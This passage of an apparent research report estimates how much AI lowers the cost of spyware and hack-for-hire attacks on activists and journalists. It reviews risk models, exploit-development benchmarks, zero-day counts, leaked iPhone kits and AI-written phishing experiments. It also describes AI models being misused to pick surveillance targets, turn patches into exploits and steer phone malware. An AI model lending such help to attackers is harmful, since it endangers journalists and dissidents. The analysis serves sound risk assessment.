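If the DeepMind survey's averages applied to a real operation, making weaponisation ten times cheaper would cut the operation's total cost by 32 percent, and doing the same for delivery would cut it by about 7 percent. The survey's definition of a bottleneck also has a weakness. Under the formula, a phase that only just reaches the 10 percent threshold can never save an attacker more than a tenth of the total cost, so it hardly limits the operation.

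Whether cheaper operations lead to more operations depends partly on who saves the money, so an estimate of uplift has to specify whose costs are falling. With a fixed budget, the attacker who saves 54 percent could afford about 2.2 times as many operations. But if a spyware vendor makes the saving and keeps its prices unchanged, its customers can't afford any more than before.

### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and harm

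Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, start from harm instead of cost. Their model, developed at SaferAI, has four factors:

Annual risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

They applied it to nine scenarios, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a leading state stealing missile designs. For each one, they estimated a baseline from published data, mostly from before attackers made serious use of AI, and had a cybersecurity expert review it.

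Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's probability of success by breaking it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. They assume that every step has to succeed for the attack to succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities. An attack with three steps that each work half the time succeeds one time in eight.

This differs from adding up costs, because doubling the success rate of any one step doubles the success rate of the whole attack, however little that step costs. Writing a message might take a tenth of the budget and still be the step where most attacks fail. A step that already works 90 percent of the time has little room to improve, and the researchers did not ask for new estimates of steps with a baseline success rate of 85 percent or more. Ideally, an estimate of how much AI helps would use both the cost and the failure rate of each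 step.

The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to link AI capability to risk. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers asked experts to assume that a model could solve a particular task, and then to estimate each factor for attackers with access to that model. The experts were not asked to predict AI progress. Repeating this with progressively harder tasks produces a table that converts benchmark results into risk. When a new model comes out, analysts can look up its score in the table without running another survey.

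Nine experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In a Delphi study, they gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Each had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, which was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios. For those, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

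A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the combined estimate is. All the values in a draw come from the same expert because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the others.

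Murray and colleagues also calculate two narrower measures:

Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker at baseline × attackers at baseline)

Efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success at baseline

In another invented example, 20 hack-for-hire groups each make 50 attempts a year, and 4 percent of attempts succeed. AI attracts five more groups, raises attempts to 80 per group and lifts the success rate to 6 percent. Attempts double from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, so the volume uplift is 2. The efficacy uplift is 1.5. Successful attacks triple, from 40 to 120.

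In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than at baseline. The biggest increase was in the amateur phishing scenario, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to personalise emails and gather information about targets. Hack-for-hire groups do similar work, so this weakly supports the idea that they will benefit from AI sooner than spyware vendors.

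The estimated risk fell for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware attacks on large companies. This does not show that AI makes state hackers less dangerous, because the decline is partly an artefact of the method. The simulated experts did argue that the AI tools of the time would cause friction for skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the average wherever the baseline included a small chance of very high values.

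In the one scenario that used both human and simulated experts, the humans expected far more uplift, sometimes more than ten times as much. The choice of whom to ask can therefore affect the estimate as much as the AI model's abilities do. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for other experts to dispute. Their list of quantities to estimate is probably the most useful part of their work.

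### Building an estimate around one bottleneck

GovAI takes a narrower approach in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which studies malware that spreads by itself and destroys or encrypts data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two best-known cases, WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage.

They argue that one step, developing an "elite exploit", holds back such attacks. They use this term for an exploit that takes over a system remotely, gains extensive control of it, needs no action by the victim and works on more than 10 million systems. The zero-click exploit chains in the best mercenary spyware closely resemble these exploits.

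Their main evidence comes from a leak. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two worms then used the leaked code, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. The dataset of major attacks they use contains no other worm attack since 2009. NSA analysts had reportedly spent almost a year on the most important exploit, whereas a destructive component comparable to those in the two worms now sells for about $1,000.

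The same episode suggests that the other steps are not trivial. Anyone could download the leaked exploits, yet the two devastating worms came from North Korean and Russian state hackers, and even the North Korean code was full of errors. Some lone hackers surely wanted to do the same, but apparently none managed it before most systems had been fixed.

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the probability that its members are capable of an attack by the probability that at least one would be willing to launch it. If *p* is the result for one class, the probability of at least one attack in a year is:

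1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

The expected damage is this figure multiplied by the damage from an attack. The calculation is then repeated for a hypothetical test result in which AI enables 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop elite exploits within three months. The increase in expected damage over the baseline is AI's contribution.

Halstead and Righetti's median estimates can be used for a rough calculation of AI's effect. For individual professional hackers, they put the probability of being able to develop an elite exploit at 0.1 percent, the probability of being able to do the rest of the work at 8 percent, and willingness at 85 percent. Multiplied together, these give a 0.007 percent chance of an attack per year. If AI raised the probability of developing the exploit to 25 percent, the chance of an attack would rise 250-fold,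 but only to 1.7 percent, because the rest of the work would become the bottleneck. If AI also raised the probability of being able to do that work to 50 percent, the chance of an attack would reach almost 11 percent. Halstead and Righetti think a model that could write elite exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too.

They also surveyed 13 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and eight experts on cybersecurity and AI. Only four of the experts took part in a second round. Respondents estimated the probability that worms of this kind would cause at least one attack with $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Under the hypothetical test result, the median expert's estimate rose 3.5-fold to 41 percent and the median superforecaster's tripled to 15 percent. Expected annual damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert, and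 from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

Halstead and Righetti consider the two baseline damage figures implausible because they are about ten times higher than the historical record implies. The relative increases may be more reliable, but they come from the same few people.

The survey predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that marked a dramatic improvement in exploit development in 2026. The median expert had expected AI to reach the hypothetical level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative. They did not investigate Mythos in depth, but find it hard to rule out that a freely available version without safeguards would already meet their condition.

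That condition is a good model for other evaluations. It specifies who uses the AI, how long they have and what share of them succeed, none of which a solve rate includes. An equivalent for attacks on civil society might be the share of hack-for-hire workers who, with a month and an AI model, could run a deception that now takes an experienced team.

### Where the methods fit civil society badly

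None of SaferAI's nine scenarios has a civil society target. The victims are mostly companies, banks, hospitals and power utilities, and the espionage scenario involves a large weapons contractor. Law firms appear, but as businesses whose valuable data criminals could hold to ransom. The DeepMind survey used attacks with exceptionally high impact, which almost by definition excludes the hacking of a single activist. Rodriguez and colleagues mention APT42, an Iranian state group that targets NGOs, media organisations and activists, as an attacker whose methods defenders could imitate in exercises. GovAI's report leaves out state espionage.

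Dollars are a poor measure of the harm. The Jordanian human rights defender's $7,000 fine is far smaller than the average ransom of about $100,000 in SaferAI's scenario for smaller companies, but a dollar figure would leave out the fear among the defender's contacts and the work that others gave up.

Uplift is a ratio, so if AI leaves the harm per successful attack unchanged, harm cancels out. Researchers could then multiply volume uplift by efficacy uplift without estimating, for example, the harm of exposing a journalist's sources. They would need to measure harm only to compare civil society with other victims, or if AI made each successful attack more harmful, for instance by letting a government read everything on a phone instead of a small part.

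A bigger problem is that volume uplift counts attacks regardless of who the victims are. If spyware customers aimed twice as many attacks at civil society but launched no more attacks overall, the volume uplift would still be 1. A useful estimate would have to count attacks on civil society separately.

SaferAI's formula also sets no limit on the number of infections, but spyware licences do. Suppose a customer makes 400 attempts and 20 percent succeed, which gives 80 infections. If AI doubled the success rate, the formula would predict 160. But the leaked 2022 Predator offer capped infections at 100, so a customer with that licence would get an uplift of 1.25 instead of 2. The number of infections with licensed spyware is the smaller of what the attacker could achieve and what the licence allows.

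GovAI's result is even harder to apply here. Its estimate rises so steeply because many people would be willing to release a destructive worm but can't make one. Governments that want to spy on their critics, however, can already pay a vendor for access. Halstead and Righetti count NSO Group and Paragon among the few organisations known to have developed elite exploits since 2020. For these vendors and their customers, AI would make an existing ability cheaper. A similar rise could still come from people who want to hack activists and can neither buy a licence nor build a substitute, but nobody has published an estimate of how many there are.

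Another weakness is that the test scores are, at best, indirect evidence about hack-for-hire groups. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures deception, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a suitable benchmark as a limitation. Their phishing estimates are therefore based on how well models solve technical puzzles. DeepMind's 50 challenges include some information gathering, but the three types its researchers describe are exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks.

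### What data an estimate would need

The documented campaigns supply some of the inputs for each method, but rarely the ones that matter most.

| Method | Inputs for civil society | Available from documented campaigns | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Cost of each step in money and working days | Licence prices, NSO's total research spending, who performs each step | Staff time spent on choosing targets, deceiving them and reading their data |
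| SaferAI | Attackers, attempts, success rates, harm | Partial counts of customers and targets, some licence limits | Failed attempts, the total number of attackers |
| GovAI | One limiting step, attackers' capability and willingness, harm | Signs that exploits are scarce, repeated attacks after exposure | Counts of attacks before and after exploits became easier to get |

The gap in the DeepMind row may be the easiest to fill. DeepMind's researchers, who also lacked the original attackers' accounts of their work, gave experts a detailed description of each attack and asked how long it would take to repeat. Investigators have described the fake identities and login pages used in the phishing campaign against the Egyptian journalists, so someone could ask experts the same question about that campaign. Their answers in working days would be educated guesses, but even a rough figure for the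 share of time spent on deception would make scores on persuasion tests much easier to interpret.

Success rates are harder to obtain because the public record contains few failed attempts. Even WhatsApp's list of Pegasus targets from 2019 does not show how many of the attacks worked. Phone makers and messaging companies could help by publishing how many attacks they block and how many they believe succeeded. Without these figures, an estimate of efficacy uplift for spyware would rest entirely on expert opinion.

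Murray and colleagues face a milder version of the same problem with ordinary cybercrime. Companies often hide breaches to protect their reputations, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. But governments and security firms collect data on ransomware every year. No comparable data exist for attacks on civil society, so the ranges around any estimate would have to be wider than SaferAI's.

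To test for a bottleneck as GovAI does, researchers could look for moments when access to exploits suddenly changed, such as when the iPhone exploit kits Coruna and DarkSword spread beyond their original users. If groups that could never have afforded a licence began hacking activists' phones soon afterwards, that would suggest a lack of exploits had been holding them back. If little changed, the limit would more likely be staff, interest or fear of consequences. The comparison would be rough, because investigators tend to search harder for an exploit once it is public, and would find more victims even if attacks had not increased.

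## Finding and exploiting flaws in phones

Most people who study high-end spyware regard exploits as its bottleneck, because they are rare, expensive and easily lost once Apple or Google fixes the flaw. If AI removed this bottleneck, it could change the spyware market more than by making any other step cheaper. AI models can now write exploits for browsers and servers, but there is much less evidence that they can do so for phones.

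### Why phone exploits are scarce

In *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki attribute the scarcity of iPhone exploits to secrecy and a shortage of talent. Apple makes its phones harder to attack with each release, and the few companies and government contractors that can get past its protections keep their methods secret. Most people with the necessary skills already work for Apple or for firms that build exploits or defend against them. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write for iVerify, which sells phone security and benefits from alarm about iPhone attacks, but this part of their account fits the $59 million that NSO spent on research and development in 2024 alone.

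Contestants at the Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 hacking contest earned $560,000 for exploits of the Pixel 10, a recent Google phone (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). This price is more recent than those in the leaked spyware licences. A spyware vendor would probably have to pay more for the same work, because it is also paying for secrecy, whereas contest entries go to the phone's maker, which fixes the flaws.

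### Zero-days used in 2025

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days that attackers are known to have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. For the first time, Google attributed more of the year's zero-days to spyware vendors and their customers than to state espionage groups.

Spyware vendors' lead over state groups is narrow, and Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days. SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* reports that spyware vendors used 15 and state groups used 12, with three more probably used by each. Counting the probable cases, spyware vendors used 43 percent of the attributed zero-days, or 20 percent of the total. Attributing the other 48 could easily reverse the order.

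Only 15 of the 90 flaws were in mobile operating systems, enough for about five chains of three flaws each. The number of mobile flaws was up from nine in 2024, but there may not have been more attacks. Charrier and colleagues explain that several chains had grown to three or more flaws as phones became better protected, and that researchers recovered more complete chains where they had previously found fragments. If the number rises again in 2026, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI.

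Attackers do not always need a chain of exploits. In one case, a single flaw in Samsung's software gave access to all the photos and videos on a phone. This is far less access than Pegasus provides, but it could still expose a journalist who photographs documents. Estimates based only on full chains will leave out these cheaper attacks.

### The case that AI will widen the spyware market

The Atlantic Council argued in May 2026 that the difficulty of finding flaws had limited the spyware industry to some extent, and that AI was removing this obstacle. It expects moderately skilled vendors to expand, new vendors and states with their own tools to enter the field, and more people to be able to operate spyware.

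The argument opens with the AI-developed zero-day that Google reported that month. The Atlantic Council says it would have bypassed two-factor authentication across Google products. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that the flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser, and that an attacker needed a valid username and password to use it.

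A criminal group had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first and alerting the tool's maker. Google has high confidence that the group used an AI model, though it does not believe the model was Gemini. The code was formatted as tidily as a textbook and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

The flaw also differed from those in most phone exploits. The tool's developer had added an exception that contradicted the login rule, and Google finds that language models are good at spotting such contradictions because they can work out what a programmer intended. Exploits for browsers and the core of an operating system more often depend on errors in how software handles memory, which are harder to turn into a working attack. The case is good evidence that criminals use AI to find flaws, but it provides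 little evidence about phones.

### What Mythos Preview could exploit

Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, are more relevant. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One of its browser exploits combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

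A month later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two new benchmarks from university researchers. ExploitBench uses known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. ExploitGym adds flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and in many open-source programs. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year.

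| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Full control of open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: full control of V8, 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits, 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |

A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. But the most serious of these findings only let an attacker crash a machine, not take it over. The model also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that runs virtual machines. Spyware vendors need control of the phone, so finding a flaw is only part of their costs.

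Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is striking evidence that AI can replace skill, but the engineers worked at the company that built the model and could presumably ask experts for help. A controlled trial with outsiders would be more convincing.

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. This is especially relevant to spyware, whose buyers value reliability because an attacker may get only one attempt at a target, and a failed attempt can crash the phone or leave traces.

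### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit development was real.

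Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262 percent above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantage in discovery is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

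If this is right, spyware vendors may have been able to find flaws cheaply even before Mythos, and a baseline from early 2026 would already include that saving. The newer saving would come from turning flaws into exploits, which is the scarcer skill.

Finding flaws still matters, because a vendor with many flaws can build a working chain even if it fails to exploit most of them. Mythos Preview exploited about 17 percent of the flaws in ExploitGym. A generous estimate would assume that the same rate holds for phones, that each flaw is an independent chance and that a chain has three links. The model would then complete a chain about 3 percent of the time with two candidate flaws for each link, and about 60 percent of the time with ten.

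### No public test on an updated phone

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to show an AI model building a full exploit chain against a current, fully updated phone. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index cover hacking puzzles, simulated networks, web applications, browser engines, operating system code and cryptocurrency contracts, but not phones. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can discover flaws in mobile software, which is an earlier step than exploiting them.

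Two results from October 2026 come closer. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build a chain of three Chrome flaws in six days. The chain let XBOW run code on a Windows computer, and Google has since fixed all three flaws. At the quoted value of $250,000, the chain was worth more than $40,000 per day of work, though XBOW's staff were experts and this figure does not account for the cost of the model.

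The other result is from Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed. They include one-click attacks on Chrome and Safari, a zero-click attack on Linux and a way past the Android lock screen. These were laboratory tests, and the reported flaws now have fixes, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

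The Safari attack is probably the closest public result to iPhone spyware. But Safari also runs on Macs, and an attacker who breaks into a phone's browser still has to take over the rest of the system. The lock-screen attack is more relevant to police who have seized a phone than to a government spying on someone abroad. If AI makes such attacks cheaper, states like Jordan might depend less on companies such as Cellebrite.

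There are several reasons why success on browsers, servers or older software may not carry over to phones:

- **Protections.** The main ExploitGym results come from tests with standard security protections switched off. A current phone has all of them switched on, together with others that desktop computers lack.
- **Known flaws.** Both benchmarks describe the flaw to the model, and the software's makers have already fixed it. Details of some of these flaws may have been in the training data. An attacker who wants to break into an updated phone has to start without this help.
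- **Secret techniques.** Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki point out that much of the iPhone's code is public, including its browser engine and the core of its operating system. The methods for exploiting it were mostly secret, at least until 2026, so a model had little to learn from.
- **Stealth.** An exploit passes a benchmark by working. Spyware also has to stay hidden, or investigators may find the exploit and get it blocked.

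Other differences make the benchmarks underestimate attackers. ExploitGym gave each model two hours per flaw, whereas a vendor can spend months and combine AI with its own experts. The results also apply partly to phones, because many Android apps use V8 to display web pages. Models that can exploit browsers this well would very likely be of some help with phones.

The lack of a published test does not show that the models would fail one, because a company whose model had broken into an updated iPhone would have good reason to tell Apple before anyone else. In the Pwn2Own hacking contest, contestants attack real, recent phones and the makers learn about the flaws. An AI developer could test a model the same way and publish only whether it succeeded, how long it took and how much expert help it needed.

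### What attackers did with AI in 2026

Google's later reports suggest that attackers gain more from flaws that already have a fix than from zero-days. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published in September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

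Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a large number of new zero-days. In one case, an AI agent run by a security company found a flaw in remote-access software. Within four days of the flaw's public announcement, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within the week. Flaws that defenders find with AI can therefore help attackers who write exploits before users install the fix.

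In November, Google reported that an AI system had, without human direction, studied fixes to popular web applications, worked out which flaws they repaired and attacked sites that had not yet installed them (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind.

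Its operator seemed most interested in French websites, including those of media organisations. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many break-ins succeeded. Google did note that some AI-written exploits failed and that such tools leave recognisable traces. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

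Exploits for fixed flaws work only on phones that lack the fix, such as neglected phones and older models that get their updates late. In October 2026, Apple extended a fix to older iPhones after reports that attackers might have used the flaw against specific people (The Hacker News, *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads*, 2026). If attackers began using AI on phone updates as they do on web applications, people with old phones would suffer first, including the many activists and rural reporters who cannot afford to replace a phone every few years.

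### Will existing vendors expand?

Of the Atlantic Council's three predictions, the first seems the most plausible. Established vendors already have secret techniques that a model may lack, experts who can check its work, and waiting customers. If AI does the slow parts of exploit development, the same staff could maintain more chains or cover more types of phone. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki think models could cut an expert's work on an iPhone chain from a couple of months to weeks, days or even hours. This is a prediction, and no spyware vendor is publicly known to have built a chain with AI.

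Cheaper development does not guarantee lower costs, because defenders use the same models. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki also expect Apple and others to find flaws sooner, so each exploit would last for less time. The yearly cost of keeping one chain working is roughly:

cost of building a chain × 12 ÷ months it lasts

In a made-up example, a vendor spends €3 million a year on exploit chains that each cost €3 million to build and last a year. If AI cuts the cost of building a chain to €1 million but each one lasts six months, the vendor spends €2 million a year, a third less than before. If each one lasts only three months, the vendor spends €4 million a year, a third more than before. A vendor saves money only if the cost of building a chain falls by a larger factor than the time it lasts.

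No published figure shows how long spyware exploit chains last now or lasted before AI, so the net effect is unknown. If exploits became short-lived, vendors that can build them quickly would cope best. Slower vendors might be forced out, which could leave fewer vendors even as the remaining ones became more productive.

### Will new vendors enter?

The evidence for new vendors is mixed. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months. XBOW's work with a public OpenAI model in October suggests they were about right. A start-up no longer needs a special arrangement with an AI company to get help with a browser exploit, though the company's safeguards may block some requests.

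But XBOW is a specialist security company, so its success does not show that beginners could do the same. A new vendor would also need experts to keep the exploits reliable, ways to deliver them, hidden servers and customers willing to trust it. Candiru did this with 70 employees before AI was much help. AI might let a similar company start with 20, which would be a significant reduction, but most would-be entrants still could not assemble a team of 20 good exploit developers.

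States that want their own tools are perhaps more likely newcomers. They do not need customers or profits, and some can compel telephone companies to help with delivery. The May Google Threat Intelligence Group report describes how APT45, a North Korean state group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, building a collection that would have been impractical to manage without AI. But North Korea already had capable hackers. A similar effort by a government with few hackers of its own would matter more to activists, and no such case has come to light.

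### Will more people be able to use spyware?

AI can do little to make licensed spyware easier to use. If WhatsApp's lawyers were right about Pegasus, an officer only had to enter a phone number. The Atlantic Council's prediction makes more sense for people who have obtained exploits without the software and support that normally come with them.

Google has found one example of AI helping to operate malware on a phone. A malicious Android app sent a description of the screen to a Gemini model, which decided where to tap. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, the malware's design would let an attacker give it various goals. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and found no apps containing it in its official store. The malware got onto phones as an app, not through an exploit chain, so it is evidence about running spyware, which is a later step than finding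 and exploiting flaws.

The Atlantic Council's evidence for this prediction is the spread of the iPhone exploit kits Coruna and DarkSword, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Leaked kits as a rival explanation

The iPhone exploit kits Coruna and DarkSword became public knowledge in March 2026. States and criminal groups had used them against large numbers of iPhone users by planting the exploits on websites their victims were likely to visit. One gang used Coruna, which was resold according to Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, to steal cryptocurrency. Both kits later leaked in full, so techniques that a few companies had kept secret for years became available to anyone who could understand them.

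Resale and leaks are enough to explain all of this. Exploits were leaking from their owners well before AI could write them. The best-known case is the stolen NSA code used in WannaCry and NotPetya. In 2024, Google reported that a Russian group had attacked people in Mongolia with exploits identical or very similar to those of NSO and Intellexa. Nobody has established whether the group bought them, stole them or got them another way.

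The cost of hacking an iPhone could therefore fall sharply for some attackers without any help from AI. A group that could never afford an exploit chain before could now get one for free, at least for phones without the latest updates. For that group, AI's uplift is only what it adds to the leaked kit.

iVerify's view is that the leaks and AI reinforce each other. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki stress that "Bugs are not exploits": AI had already made it cheaper to find flaws in iPhones, but public sources did not explain how to get from a flaw to a working chain. The leaked kits do. Models can now learn from them and perhaps apply the same techniques to new flaws.

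The argument is reasonable, but nobody has published a test of its central step, which would compare how well a model exploits iPhone flaws with and without the leaked material. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki acknowledge that Apple can change its software to block some of the techniques, but they expect attackers to find similar ones. They conclude that companies need independent monitoring of employees' phones, which is close to what iVerify sells. Their technical account may still be correct, but their forecast of how common attacks will become deserves more caution.

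Future attacks could help distinguish between the two explanations. Exploits from a leaked kit stop working as people update their phones, so if leaks are the main cause, most victims should have outdated software and the attacks should decline over time. If AI is the main cause, groups with no history of exploit development should begin to use new zero-days against updated phones, and continue after Apple fixes the first ones. Investigators could check this by recording which software version each victim had and whether the exploit resembled a leaked one. A group might still have bought its zero-days from a broker, so this pattern would be good evidence of AI only if it appeared across several groups.

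## Selecting targets, deceiving them and reading stolen data

Besides using an exploit, someone running a surveillance operation has to research the target, write believable messages, answer the replies, keep servers running and go through the stolen data. Attackers have already used language models for this work against activists and journalists. Whether this lets them spy on more people depends on how much a shortage of staff was limiting them.

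### Researching people

Governments that license spyware usually research their targets themselves, while hack-for-hire groups do this research for their clients. China's security services also seem to rely on contractors. The Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* describes two groups that have, since 2025, targeted Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists and the journalists who cover them. The lab has high confidence that both groups are affiliated with the Chinese government, and medium confidence that they are commercial firms.

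Such contractors can be cheap. One of them, I-Soon, priced collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000, according to leaked documents. That is roughly an eighth of what NSO charged in Europe for a single slot. At these prices, AI cannot save a Chinese agency much money per job, but it could save time and provide skills the staff lack, such as languages.

AI is already good enough at researching targets to be useful. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an automated tool produced accurate profiles of 88 percent of its targets. But a government needs little research to identify its best-known critics. The Hong Kong police, for example, have offered a bounty for Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist exiled in Britain.

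Researching targets matters more when they are not well known. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian unit that used the company's Claude models to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten tweets a minute, one person would have needed more than six working weeks to read them all, although conventional software could have done part of the job. In China, a police academy student used Claude to name ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring.

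Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Even so, a government could watch many more people within the communities it already targets. One of the two groups the Citizen Lab studied sometimes targeted people with only loose ties to a persecuted community. Cheaper research would make this more common, but low-paid contractors could produce the same pattern without AI.

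### Phishing experiments

Researchers have mostly tested AI-written phishing by counting clicks. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as ones written by communications professionals.

Heiding and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups. In the control group, 12 percent clicked on the link in their email. The rate was 54 percent for both emails written by human experts and fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails with a person involved. The article came out in 2026, but the models are at least two years old, because a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, appeared in 2024.

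If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, so the true rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The gap between 12 and 54 percent is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the experiment can't show whether AI was somewhat better or worse than the experts.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 7,700 participants. The researchers' system started from an email address, collected personal information about its owner and wrote a tailored message. According to the security training company Phishing Tackle, these messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. A thousand of them would cost about $30, or two hours' pay at $15 an hour.

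People also find such messages believable when they have time to examine them. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gave AI-written messages an average realism rating of 4.17, compared with 3.77 for another set of phishing emails. They were less suspicious of AI-written messages that seemed more personal. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, because people asked to judge an email read it differently from people going through their inbox.

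An attacker who now sends generic messages could therefore deceive several times as many people by switching to AI. The group that targeted the two Egyptian journalists already tailored its messages, so its success rate might hardly change, but it could do the same work with fewer people.

A target can also click a link without being hacked. Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, received a message from someone posing as a Uyghur film director and followed a link in a later email. He became suspicious when the page asked for his Google password, and closed it. An experiment that counts clicks would have recorded this as a success. The attackers then sent him a fake security alert in traditional Chinese characters, which he does not read, a mistake AI could easily have prevented.

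Another difference is that a government's list of critics is short. An attacker with 50 journalists to hack gains little from being able to write to 50,000 people, but can write to each of the 50 more often. Lau received at least 13 phishing emails in about a month. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was about 49 percent. The real figure is probably lower, since people grow warier with each attempt. Each message is also potential evidence, and Lau passed hers to the Citizen Lab.

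### Keeping up a false identity

When a first message fails, some attackers try to build trust over days or weeks. The group that the Citizen Lab calls SEQUIN CARP tried this on Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated an investigation into China's repression abroad for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. It posed as a court official whom a Chinese news outlet had reported as a fugitive. It probably also ran an X account in his name, with photos and replies to commenters, in case she checked who he was.

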